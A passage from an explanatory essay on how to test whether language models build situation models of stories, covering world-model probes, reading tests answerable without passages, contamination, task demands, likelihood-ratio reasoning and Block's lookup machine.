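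| Training routes | Next turn legal | Location readable by probe | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Without detours, at least 96% of each model's routes were valid, and the first model found the shortest route 97% of the time. But a 1% chance of a detour at each turn cut the first model's valid routes from 99% to 69%. The training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so only about a third of journeys would have had a detour, and the model must have failed on nearly all of those.

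Some of the low scores may come from the measures. A model trained on shortest routes may reject a legal turn because it wastes time, which would lower its distinction score. This doesn't explain low compression scores, since the best route from a corner doesn't depend on how the driver got there. But compression is a very strict test, because one mismatch in 30 sampled continuations counts as failure. The random-walk model scored only 50% on it and still handled detours well.

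Vafa and colleagues applied the same measures to two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on randomly generated games scored 98% for compression and 100% for distinction recall, and detours hardly affected it. The version trained on championship games scored 0% for compression, meaning it couldn't recognise the same position when it arose from different moves, and 27% for distinction recall. With a 10% chance of a random move at each turn, it completed only 5% of games legally. These results complicate one of Beckmann and Queloz's arguments. They observe that the championship model's choices depended on squares all over the board, and take this as a sign that it grasps the board as a system.

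Their third test is closest to ordinary comprehension. Language models read clues about how three people are sitting in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues allowed only one arrangement, but its compression score was 21%. It often accepted a new clue after one set of clues but rejected it after another set that allowed the same arrangements. Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters did best, at 53%, although the paper's text says no model exceeded 40%.

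A compression score of 21% doesn't mean that GPT-4 was wrong about most clues. The test used five further clues per pair, and the model had to judge each one alike both times. If it judges any clue correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, then:

probability of passing = (p² + (1 − p)²)⁵

A p of 0.84 gives 21%. GPT-4 might therefore have represented the seating correctly and made scattered mistakes in applying it. Repeating each set of statements unchanged would show how many mismatches come from such mistakes.

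### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A model can also predict a system extremely well without having learned the law behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in later positions. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. By Newton's law, the force between two bodies depends on their masses and falls with the square of the distance between them. They instead found a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems.

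A planet's path barely reveals its own mass, so the model couldn't have calculated the force from the path alone. The experimenters therefore included two known forces from each test orbit in the extra training. Only the distance then varied along an orbit, but the formulas were still wrong. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law from the same data.

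The general method is to test how a model extends a new task beyond a few examples. The experimenters invent many small tasks whose answers depend only on the true state, such as the position on an Othello board, and train the model briefly on each. If the model has learned to use the board position, it should give the same answer whenever the board is the same and tend to give different answers when the boards differ.

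On a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), an Othello model scored 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second. An untrained copy scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on the game had not improved either score. The trained model was especially likely to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues had a model reconstruct boards, it often got squares wrong but the legal moves right. The model seems to have kept only the information about the board that its training rewarded.

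In another of their tests, however, the new task was to say which colour had more discs, and the trained model was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one. The trained model must have represented a good deal about the board, even though it didn't organise every new task around it.

They also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading models of 2025. Each model was given a planet's positions and ten of the corresponding forces, and had to predict the rest. The results were mostly poor. But the prompt labelled the forces "outcomes" and never mentioned force, so a physicist who knew Newton's law might also have failed to guess what the numbers were.

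### Does a model built on demand count?

A model might answer every question about a story correctly by gathering facts only when each question arrives. That timing doesn't rule out a situation model, because Van Dijk and Kintsch's definition doesn't specify when the reader has to build one. People also leave many inferences until they need them. A language model can gather facts without an explicit question, because it predicts a next token at every point in the text. The models given the passage about the vegetarian's cheeseburger assigned a lower probability to the order before anyone asked about it.

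Beckmann and Queloz offer a way to argue the case from mechanisms. They take understanding to mean grasping connections, and distinguish three kinds. A model has *conceptual understanding* if it represents different descriptions of one thing in the same way. It has *state-of-the-world understanding* if it connects such representations into facts and can update them. It has *principled understanding* if it replaces many memorised cases with one procedure that covers them all. A representation counts only if it responds to the right things and changing it changes the model's behaviour to match.

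An answer can meet those conditions even if the model works it out only when asked. In the swap experiment, the model uses the swap to connect Box R to the sock, and interfering with that connection changes its answer. The model therefore seems to have state-of-the-world understanding of at least one box.

The case against starts from the same account. Othello-GPT impresses Beckmann and Queloz partly because it can use information about all the squares together. Seven separate searches for the contents of seven boxes need not produce a representation of one scene. In the story with two pills, a model that relies on the tag will output that Box 0 is empty and Box 3 holds only a jar, so the second pill is missing from a box that nobody opened. The model has no record of the whole scene that would reveal the mistake.

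Whether a model keeps a running record of the situation or works out each answer on demand seems less important than whether its answers are consistent. The swap procedure runs late but still finds the right object. The removal tag fails because it ignores the box, and it would cause the same errors in a running record. On-demand answers should count as a situation model if they agree with one another across all the questions the story supports, including unexpected ones. If they don't, the language model has at best represented pieces of the situation.

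An experimenter can test this without examining the model's internals by asking about each of the seven boxes in a separate conversation and giving credit only if the answers put every object in exactly the right box. Two stories that reach the same arrangement by different moves should also produce the same seven answers.

Beckmann and Queloz expect good mechanisms and crude shortcuts to operate side by side in a model. They recommend asking which of them produced a particular answer rather than giving a single verdict on the whole model. On that view, a model could understand a swap but not a removal.

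These findings come from open models that are much weaker than the strongest models of December 2026. The two newer studies, by Liu and by Oh and Demberg, also used open models with at most 12 billion parameters. The leading models may track scenes differently, and outside researchers usually can't inspect their internal activity to find out.

Many newer models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Such a model can list the contents of every box after each sentence, which gives it a written record regardless of what its internal activity contains. Tang and colleagues suggest that writing out steps helps because the model then combines facts over shorter stretches of text. But a model can write a wrong step and still give the right final answer, so it may not rely on that record. An experimenter can check by changing one entry in the record, such as which box holds the pill, and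 seeing whether the answer changes with it.

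## What could show a claim of deep understanding to be false

When a language model passes a comprehension test, a sceptic can say that it used a shortcut or had already seen the questions in training. When a model fails, an enthusiast can say that the instructions confused it. These explanations mean that no result has to change anyone's mind. Researchers can't ignore them, because each is sometimes correct, but they can test what each one predicts.

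### Answering without the text

The simplest way to check whether a pass on a reading test shows understanding of the text is to ask the questions without the text. Janice Keenan and Rebecca Betjemann did this with the third edition of the Gray Oral Reading Test, which specialists use to identify students who read poorly. They reported in 2006 that people who never saw the passages did better than chance on 86% of the questions.

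College students can do something similar on the Nelson-Denny Reading Test. Lee, Godwin and Drieghe cite scores of 44% to 47% without the passages, where guessing would give 20%. If students guess among five options whenever they don't know the answer, then:

score = k + (1 − k) ÷ 5

The scores imply that k, the share of answers the students already know, is between 0.30 and 0.34. Lee and colleagues conclude that the test clearly measures more than general knowledge. That seems right, but the students could answer about a third of the questions without reading anything.

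*Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT* reported in 1990 that undergraduates also scored well above chance on the reading section of the American college entrance test without seeing the passages. Students who did better without the passages tended to have higher verbal SAT scores, and questions that were hard without a passage tended to be hard with it. The paper concludes that the section "substantially measures factors unrelated to reading comprehension". The above-chance scores support this conclusion better than the correlations do, because good readers also tend to know more and to be better at ruling out implausible answers.

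Test designers can fix questions that can be answered without reading the passage. Therapro's sales page, *Gray Oral Reading Tests Fifth Edition GORT 5*, reports that the fifth edition's comprehension questions are all new and that studies show they depend on the passages.

The same check exposed a weakness in a well-known test for language models. The Winograd Schema Challenge of 2012 uses pairs of sentences that differ by a word, such as "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too small" and the same sentence ending in "large". The task is to say whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. By 2020, models were getting more than 90% right. *Toward Best Research Practices in AI Psychology* (Ivanova, 2023) describes how researchers then removed the first half of each sentence, leaving only "because it's too small". That fragment should favour neither noun, yet the models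 still did better than chance.

Ivanova concludes that the high scores reflected flaws in the test, not deep knowledge of the world. The results on the fragments alone don't establish this. A model that scored 60% on the fragments and 90% on the whole sentences would have used information from the missing half, although it could have done so through another shortcut.

The test questions may also have been in the model's training data, which researchers call *contamination*. Outsiders usually can't search a commercial model's training data, but they can test the model on new questions of the same difficulty, where it should do worse if contamination raised its score. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe results that fit this pattern. GPT-4 matched people on published false belief tasks, but scored about 10 percentage points below them on theory-of-mind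 tasks that researchers had written from scratch. The human scores help rule out the possibility that the new tasks were simply harder, but the comparison is imperfect because the two sets of tasks didn't test exactly the same skills.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, point out that a test can lose its value even if no questions leak. When developers spend years trying to raise scores on one test, they keep the methods that happen to suit it. Bean and colleagues recommend holding back some questions so that later models can be tested on questions nobody has worked on.

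### Failing for some other reason

Children often fail a task even though they have the ability it is meant to test, for example because they misunderstand the question or have too much to remember. Psychologists call these extra challenges *task demands*. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested whether task demands also hide what models can do, using 13 open base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

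In one of Hu and Frank's test items, a passage describes a breakfast under a tree where the water was so good that it almost made up for the lack of coffee, and the model has to predict the word "coffee". They measured the probability the model gave this word, either directly or after asking it which word was most likely to come next. The models generally gave the right word a lower probability after the explicit question. The difference was larger in smaller models, and it shrank as one 7-billion-parameter model was trained.

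Tests of grammar gave a similar result. The Pythia and OLMo models did little better than guessing when asked which of two sentences was more grammatical. Their accuracy was generally higher when the sentence they assigned the higher probability was taken as their answer.

Hu and Frank also compared writing an answer with choosing one from a list, but this evidence is weaker because guessing can produce the same pattern. Take a model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses between two options when it doesn't know. It gets k right when it has to write the answer and (1 + k)/2 right when it can choose. Hu and Frank measured the gap as a difference in log odds, which in this case is:

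gap = log( (1 + k) ÷ k )

The gap shrinks as the model improves, from 2.4 when k is 0.1 to 0.7 when k is 0.9, even though neither method hides any of the model's knowledge. Guessing can't explain the result for "coffee", since the model wasn't choosing from a list.

If task demands matter less in larger and better-trained models, they are a poor explanation when one of the strongest models of 2026 fails a plain question about a short story. That inference extrapolates a long way from models of 70 billion parameters or fewer, so it is better to test the explanation directly. An experimenter can simplify the question, or ask an equally awkward one about a fact the story states outright. If the model still fails the simplified question, or easily answers the awkward one, task demands probably weren't the problem.

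Reading tests for people have the same difficulty. Keenan, Betjemann and Olson's *Reading Comprehension Tests Vary in the Skills They Assess* compared popular American tests and found that some depend much more than others on decoding, the skill of turning print into words. Scores on different tests agree only moderately. A child who can follow a story read aloud may do badly on a test that depends heavily on decoding, so one low score isn't enough to conclude that the child can't build a situation model.

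### How much a result should count

A test bears on depth only if readers with a situation model and readers without one would get different results. The experimenter therefore has to describe a shallow rival, such as a reader who always names the last place mentioned, and estimate how often it would pass. The *likelihood ratio* then measures the strength of the evidence:

likelihood ratio of a pass = pass rate with a situation model ÷ pass rate of the shallow rival

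odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

For a failure, the experimenter divides the two failure rates instead. Here are two tests with invented pass rates:

| Test | With a situation model | Shallow rival | Ratio for a pass | Ratio for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for the rival | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Hard for the rival | 0.85 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.17 |

Suppose we initially give a model a 20% chance of having a situation model. Passing the easier test raises this to 27%, and passing the harder one raises it to 68%. Failing either test lowers it from 20% to about 5%. Failing the easier test is therefore strong evidence against a claim of deep understanding, although passing it is only weak evidence for one.

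By the same arithmetic, an excuse for failing the harder test also weakens the evidence from a pass. Suppose an enthusiast argues that confusing instructions would make half of all deep readers fail. The pass rate with a situation model then falls from 0.85 to 0.50. A failure counts for less, with a ratio of 0.56 instead of 0.17, but so does a pass, with a ratio of 5 instead of 8.5, assuming the instructions don't affect the rival.

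Sceptics face the same restriction. If they argue that a shallow reader would pass the harder test 60% of the time, the ratio for a pass falls from 8.5 to 1.4. But the ratio for a failure rises from 0.17 to 0.38, so a failure also counts for less against the claim.

A program can often carry out the rival shortcut, so we can measure the shortcut's pass rate. In the printed examples of Drożdż and Heilbron's tidying stories, copying the last container from the last sentence that names the object always gives the right answer. A correct answer on those items therefore can't favour a situation model over this shortcut.

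Shortcuts that nobody has thought of are harder to allow for. If there is a 20% chance that a shallow model uses one that works as well as a situation model on the harder test, the average pass rate for shallow models rises from 0.10 to 0.25, and the likelihood ratio falls from 8.5 to 3.4. Researchers therefore have good reason to look for shortcuts before announcing a result.

### Several tests with one shortcut

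If a model passes three tests that each have a ratio of 8.5, the ratios can be multiplied to give 614 only if the results are independent among deep readers and also among shallow ones. Suppose instead that 10% of shallow models can use a shortcut that works on all three tests, and the other 90% fail them all. Then 10% of shallow models still pass all three. If deep readers' slips are independent, they pass all three 61% of the time, so the combined ratio is only 6.1. This is lower than the ratio for one test because the extra tests give deep readers more chances to slip without making any more shallow models fail.

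Testing a model on ten thousand stories from the same template makes the score more precise, but a shortcut that works on one story may work on all of them. Ivanova recommends varied tests, each with controls for its own shortcuts, since one lucky strategy is less likely to pass them all.

High agreement between tests isn't proof that they measure the same ability either. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two conditions that together give more confidence. *Convergent validity* means that tests of one ability agree with each other, and *discriminant validity* means that they agree less with tests of other abilities. A simple model shows why both are needed:

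score = a × ability + b × shortcut + error

If the scores, the ability and the shortcut all have a variance of 1 and the parts are independent, the correlation between two tests is:

correlation = a₁a₂ + b₁b₂

When a is 0.6 on both tests and no shortcut helps, the correlation is 0.36. If a shortcut also contributes 0.5 to each score, the correlation rises to 0.61 because the tests now share a flaw.

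If scores on a story test are closely related to scores on the same questions without the story, the test is probably measuring general knowledge or skill at guessing. Moderate agreement between comprehension tests is less worrying if the tests disagree because of known differences between them, such as how much decoding they require.

### A brain hypothesis that needs a behavioural test

The hypothesis that deep understanding requires activity outside the brain's language system needs a measure of depth that doesn't come from the same brain scan. For stories about what characters believe, there are four possible outcomes:

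| | Reader passes a test of depth | Reader fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain regions for beliefs respond | fits | fits |
| Brain regions for beliefs stay quiet | contradicts | fits |

Casto and colleagues hold that such activity is necessary for deep understanding but perhaps not sufficient, so only a reader who passes the behavioural tests without it would contradict them. If researchers credit readers with deep understanding whenever the regions respond, the hypothesis becomes true by definition and they can never find such a reader.

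A study that could refute it might work as follows:

1. The experimenters write stories in which one character misses an important event. They choose questions that a stated shallow rival would usually get wrong, and check them on people outside the scanner, with and without the stories.
2. They find the belief regions separately in each participant, using other material. Casto and colleagues insist on this because the regions lie in slightly different places in different people, and averaging the scans mixes them with their neighbours.
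3. They scan participants both while they read and while they answer, because a reader may work out a character's belief only when asked.
4. They decide in advance how small a response counts as no response. One possible limit is a tenth of the region's response to the material used to find it.

If some participants consistently answered the belief questions correctly while the response in their belief regions stayed below the limit, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. The comparison has to be made within individuals, because the average response could be weak even if the regions did respond in the participants who answered correctly.

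Before the study, Casto and colleagues would also have to specify what counts as evidence for their hypothesis. They treat a response above the resting level as the strongest evidence, but they allow that a region might contribute information without one. They would need to say whether such information counts, and if it does, the experimenters would have to look for it. They would also need to name the regions, since otherwise activity anywhere outside the language system could be used to defend the hypothesis. A refutation would apply only to beliefs, and deep understanding of places or physical objects might still need other regions.

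### A machine that looks up every answer

Depth is hard to judge from behaviour alone. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that can hold a sensible typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have stored every conversation of that length in which one side's replies all make sense. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next line. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies came from the programmers.

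A machine that stored every possible story with its questions and answers would pass any comprehension test of limited length. Therefore, no score on such a test could be evidence that a system uses a situation model rather than stored answers.

Block says the machine only has to be logically possible, because his argument is against defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly, and one possible counterexample is enough to defeat a definition. He is answering the objection that the machine couldn't exist, which rests on the number of possible strings. He assumes 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and a conversation of 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe.

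The reply is a much weaker objection to using behaviour as evidence. If a story can continue with any of 20 sentences at each step, there are about 4 × 10¹⁵ stories of 12 sentences. A very large data centre might store an answer to each. There are about 10⁵² stories of 40 sentences, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. An experimenter who picks 40-sentence stories at random can be confident that no real model has looked up all the answers.

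Someone could therefore amend the definition to require sensible replies without an exponentially growing search. Block answers that the definition would then no longer be behavioural, because it would include a condition on what happens inside the machine. That seems correct, but a researcher who only wants evidence can accept the condition and use what is known about a model's size.

Another objection is that Block's machine works only because the test has a fixed length. Block replies that people couldn't pass a test that lasted 500 years either, and that even an unlimited ability to reply sensibly wouldn't logically guarantee intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues against Block that the machine lacks intelligence because of the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If so, a better description of the behaviour might exclude the machine without referring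 to how it works.

Block also mentions a more practical machine, with a smaller store of conversations and a collection of tricks. It wouldn't have to be perfect, because people also misread sentences and lose interest. This is closer to the realistic worry about language models, which is that they may combine remembered patterns with shortcuts. Behavioural tests can expose such a mixture by using new combinations of events on which the tricks fail. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) also recommends checking *procedural validity*, which is whether the process behind an answer matches the ability the test is supposed to measure.

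### Arguments that no score can affect

Some people rule out understanding in language models before seeing any test results. Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, treats a language as a mapping between words and concepts. People learn the concepts and the mapping, but a language model learns only how probable each word is in each context. Nissani then imagines two communities in very different worlds. They share no concepts, but by coincidence their languages have the same words with the same probabilities. A model trained on one language couldn't tell which world its words referred to, and Nissani concludes that it doesn't understand any of the words.

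A perfect score on every test would not refute this argument. But the argument may show less than Nissani suggests. For the coincidence to hold in every context, the two worlds would need very similar structures. Something in the other world would have to correspond to a key inside a tin that somebody carries to a cellar. A model that worked out where the key had gone would then be right about both worlds, even if it couldn't identify which one it was describing. The argument concerns what words refer to, and a model might keep track of the relations in a story even if it couldn't connect the words to the things they refer to.

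Nissani also states that current language models evidently lack a set of concepts. Researchers can test this part of the case by looking inside a model. Keller and Eisenmann report that some artificial neurons respond to specific concepts, which is evidence against Nissani's claim.

In *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, Trott calls the refusal to consider test results *axiomatic rejection*. Its supporters have to treat a model's success as a sign that the test was bad, even if they had accepted the same test for people. Trott contrasts this with the *duck test*, which holds that something that behaves as if it understands probably does. Supporters of the duck test have to decide how many tests a model must pass, and with what score. Trott prefers the duck test because it produces claims that evidence could contradict. People can also believe that understanding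 requires a situation model and still leave open whether a language model has one.

A score may also be irrelevant because "understanding" means something other than an inner representation. Schlangen (2023), in *On General Language Understanding*, treats the situation model as central to understanding a text, but also describes understanding as a social commitment. When a person claims to have understood, others can ask for reasons and hold that person responsible. Schlangen suggests that language models may be able to model understanding without being able to understand, and more questions about Ana's key wouldn't settle whether this is so.

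Trott and Schlangen both treat understanding as having several parts, so a model that fails one test may still understand something. Keller and Eisenmann similarly argue that differences between models and people don't rule out cognition in models. They cite a suggestion that a system with a different experience of the world may show theory of mind differently.

That is reasonable, but a model's difference from people could become another way to excuse its failures. A model can reach the right answer by an unusual method, but if a story puts a pill in a box that nobody then opens, a model that says the pill is not in the box is wrong about the story, however differently it understands language.

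### Stating the claim before the test

Researchers disagree about what makes a test valid in the first place. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) distinguishes three accounts of construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named for:

- On one account, researchers predict how an ability should relate to others, then check whether the scores follow those predictions. These relations form a *nomological network*, and the paper favours this account for language models.
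- Another account asks whether the evidence and assumptions justify a particular interpretation and use of the scores.
- A causal account requires that the ability really exists and helps to produce the scores.

A network for deep understanding might include the prediction that tracking objects, noticing contradictions and solving new problems correlate more strongly with each other than with memory for wording. If they didn't, researchers would have reason to doubt the tests or the idea that deep understanding is one ability. Experiments that change a model's internal activity are more relevant to the causal account.

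Many published tests fall short of simpler standards. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the benchmarks (78%) defined the ability they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Just over half of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, about a third compared the results with a human baseline, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. These percentages are somewhat rough, because when two experts reviewed the same papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

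Ivanova's 14 recommendations, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in January 2025 according to Georgia Tech (2025), cover how to design and run a test. People should answer the same questions under the same conditions as the model, because researchers often assume without direct evidence that people will do well. If another language model marks the answers, it should be a different kind of model from the one being tested, and people should check its marking on both easy and difficult items.

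Even a well-run test can't refute a claim as vague as "the model understands stories". A more specific claim could fail, for example that a particular model keeps track of objects in new 20-sentence stories, including objects that move without being named. The model would see the whole story and get credit only if it located every object correctly. The experimenters would write the stories so that a shallow method, copying the last place mentioned with each object, succeeded no more than 10% of the time. They would also check that attentive people could answer nearly all the questions with the text in view.

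The person making the claim might predict that the model will get at least 85% of the stories entirely right. With 200 independent stories and a true success rate of 85%, the standard error would be about 2.5 percentage points, so a score of 50% would be far too low to blame on chance. To allow for task demands, the experimenters could agree beforehand on one simpler version of the question and use it on another 200 stories. If the model scored about 50% again, the claim would be false.
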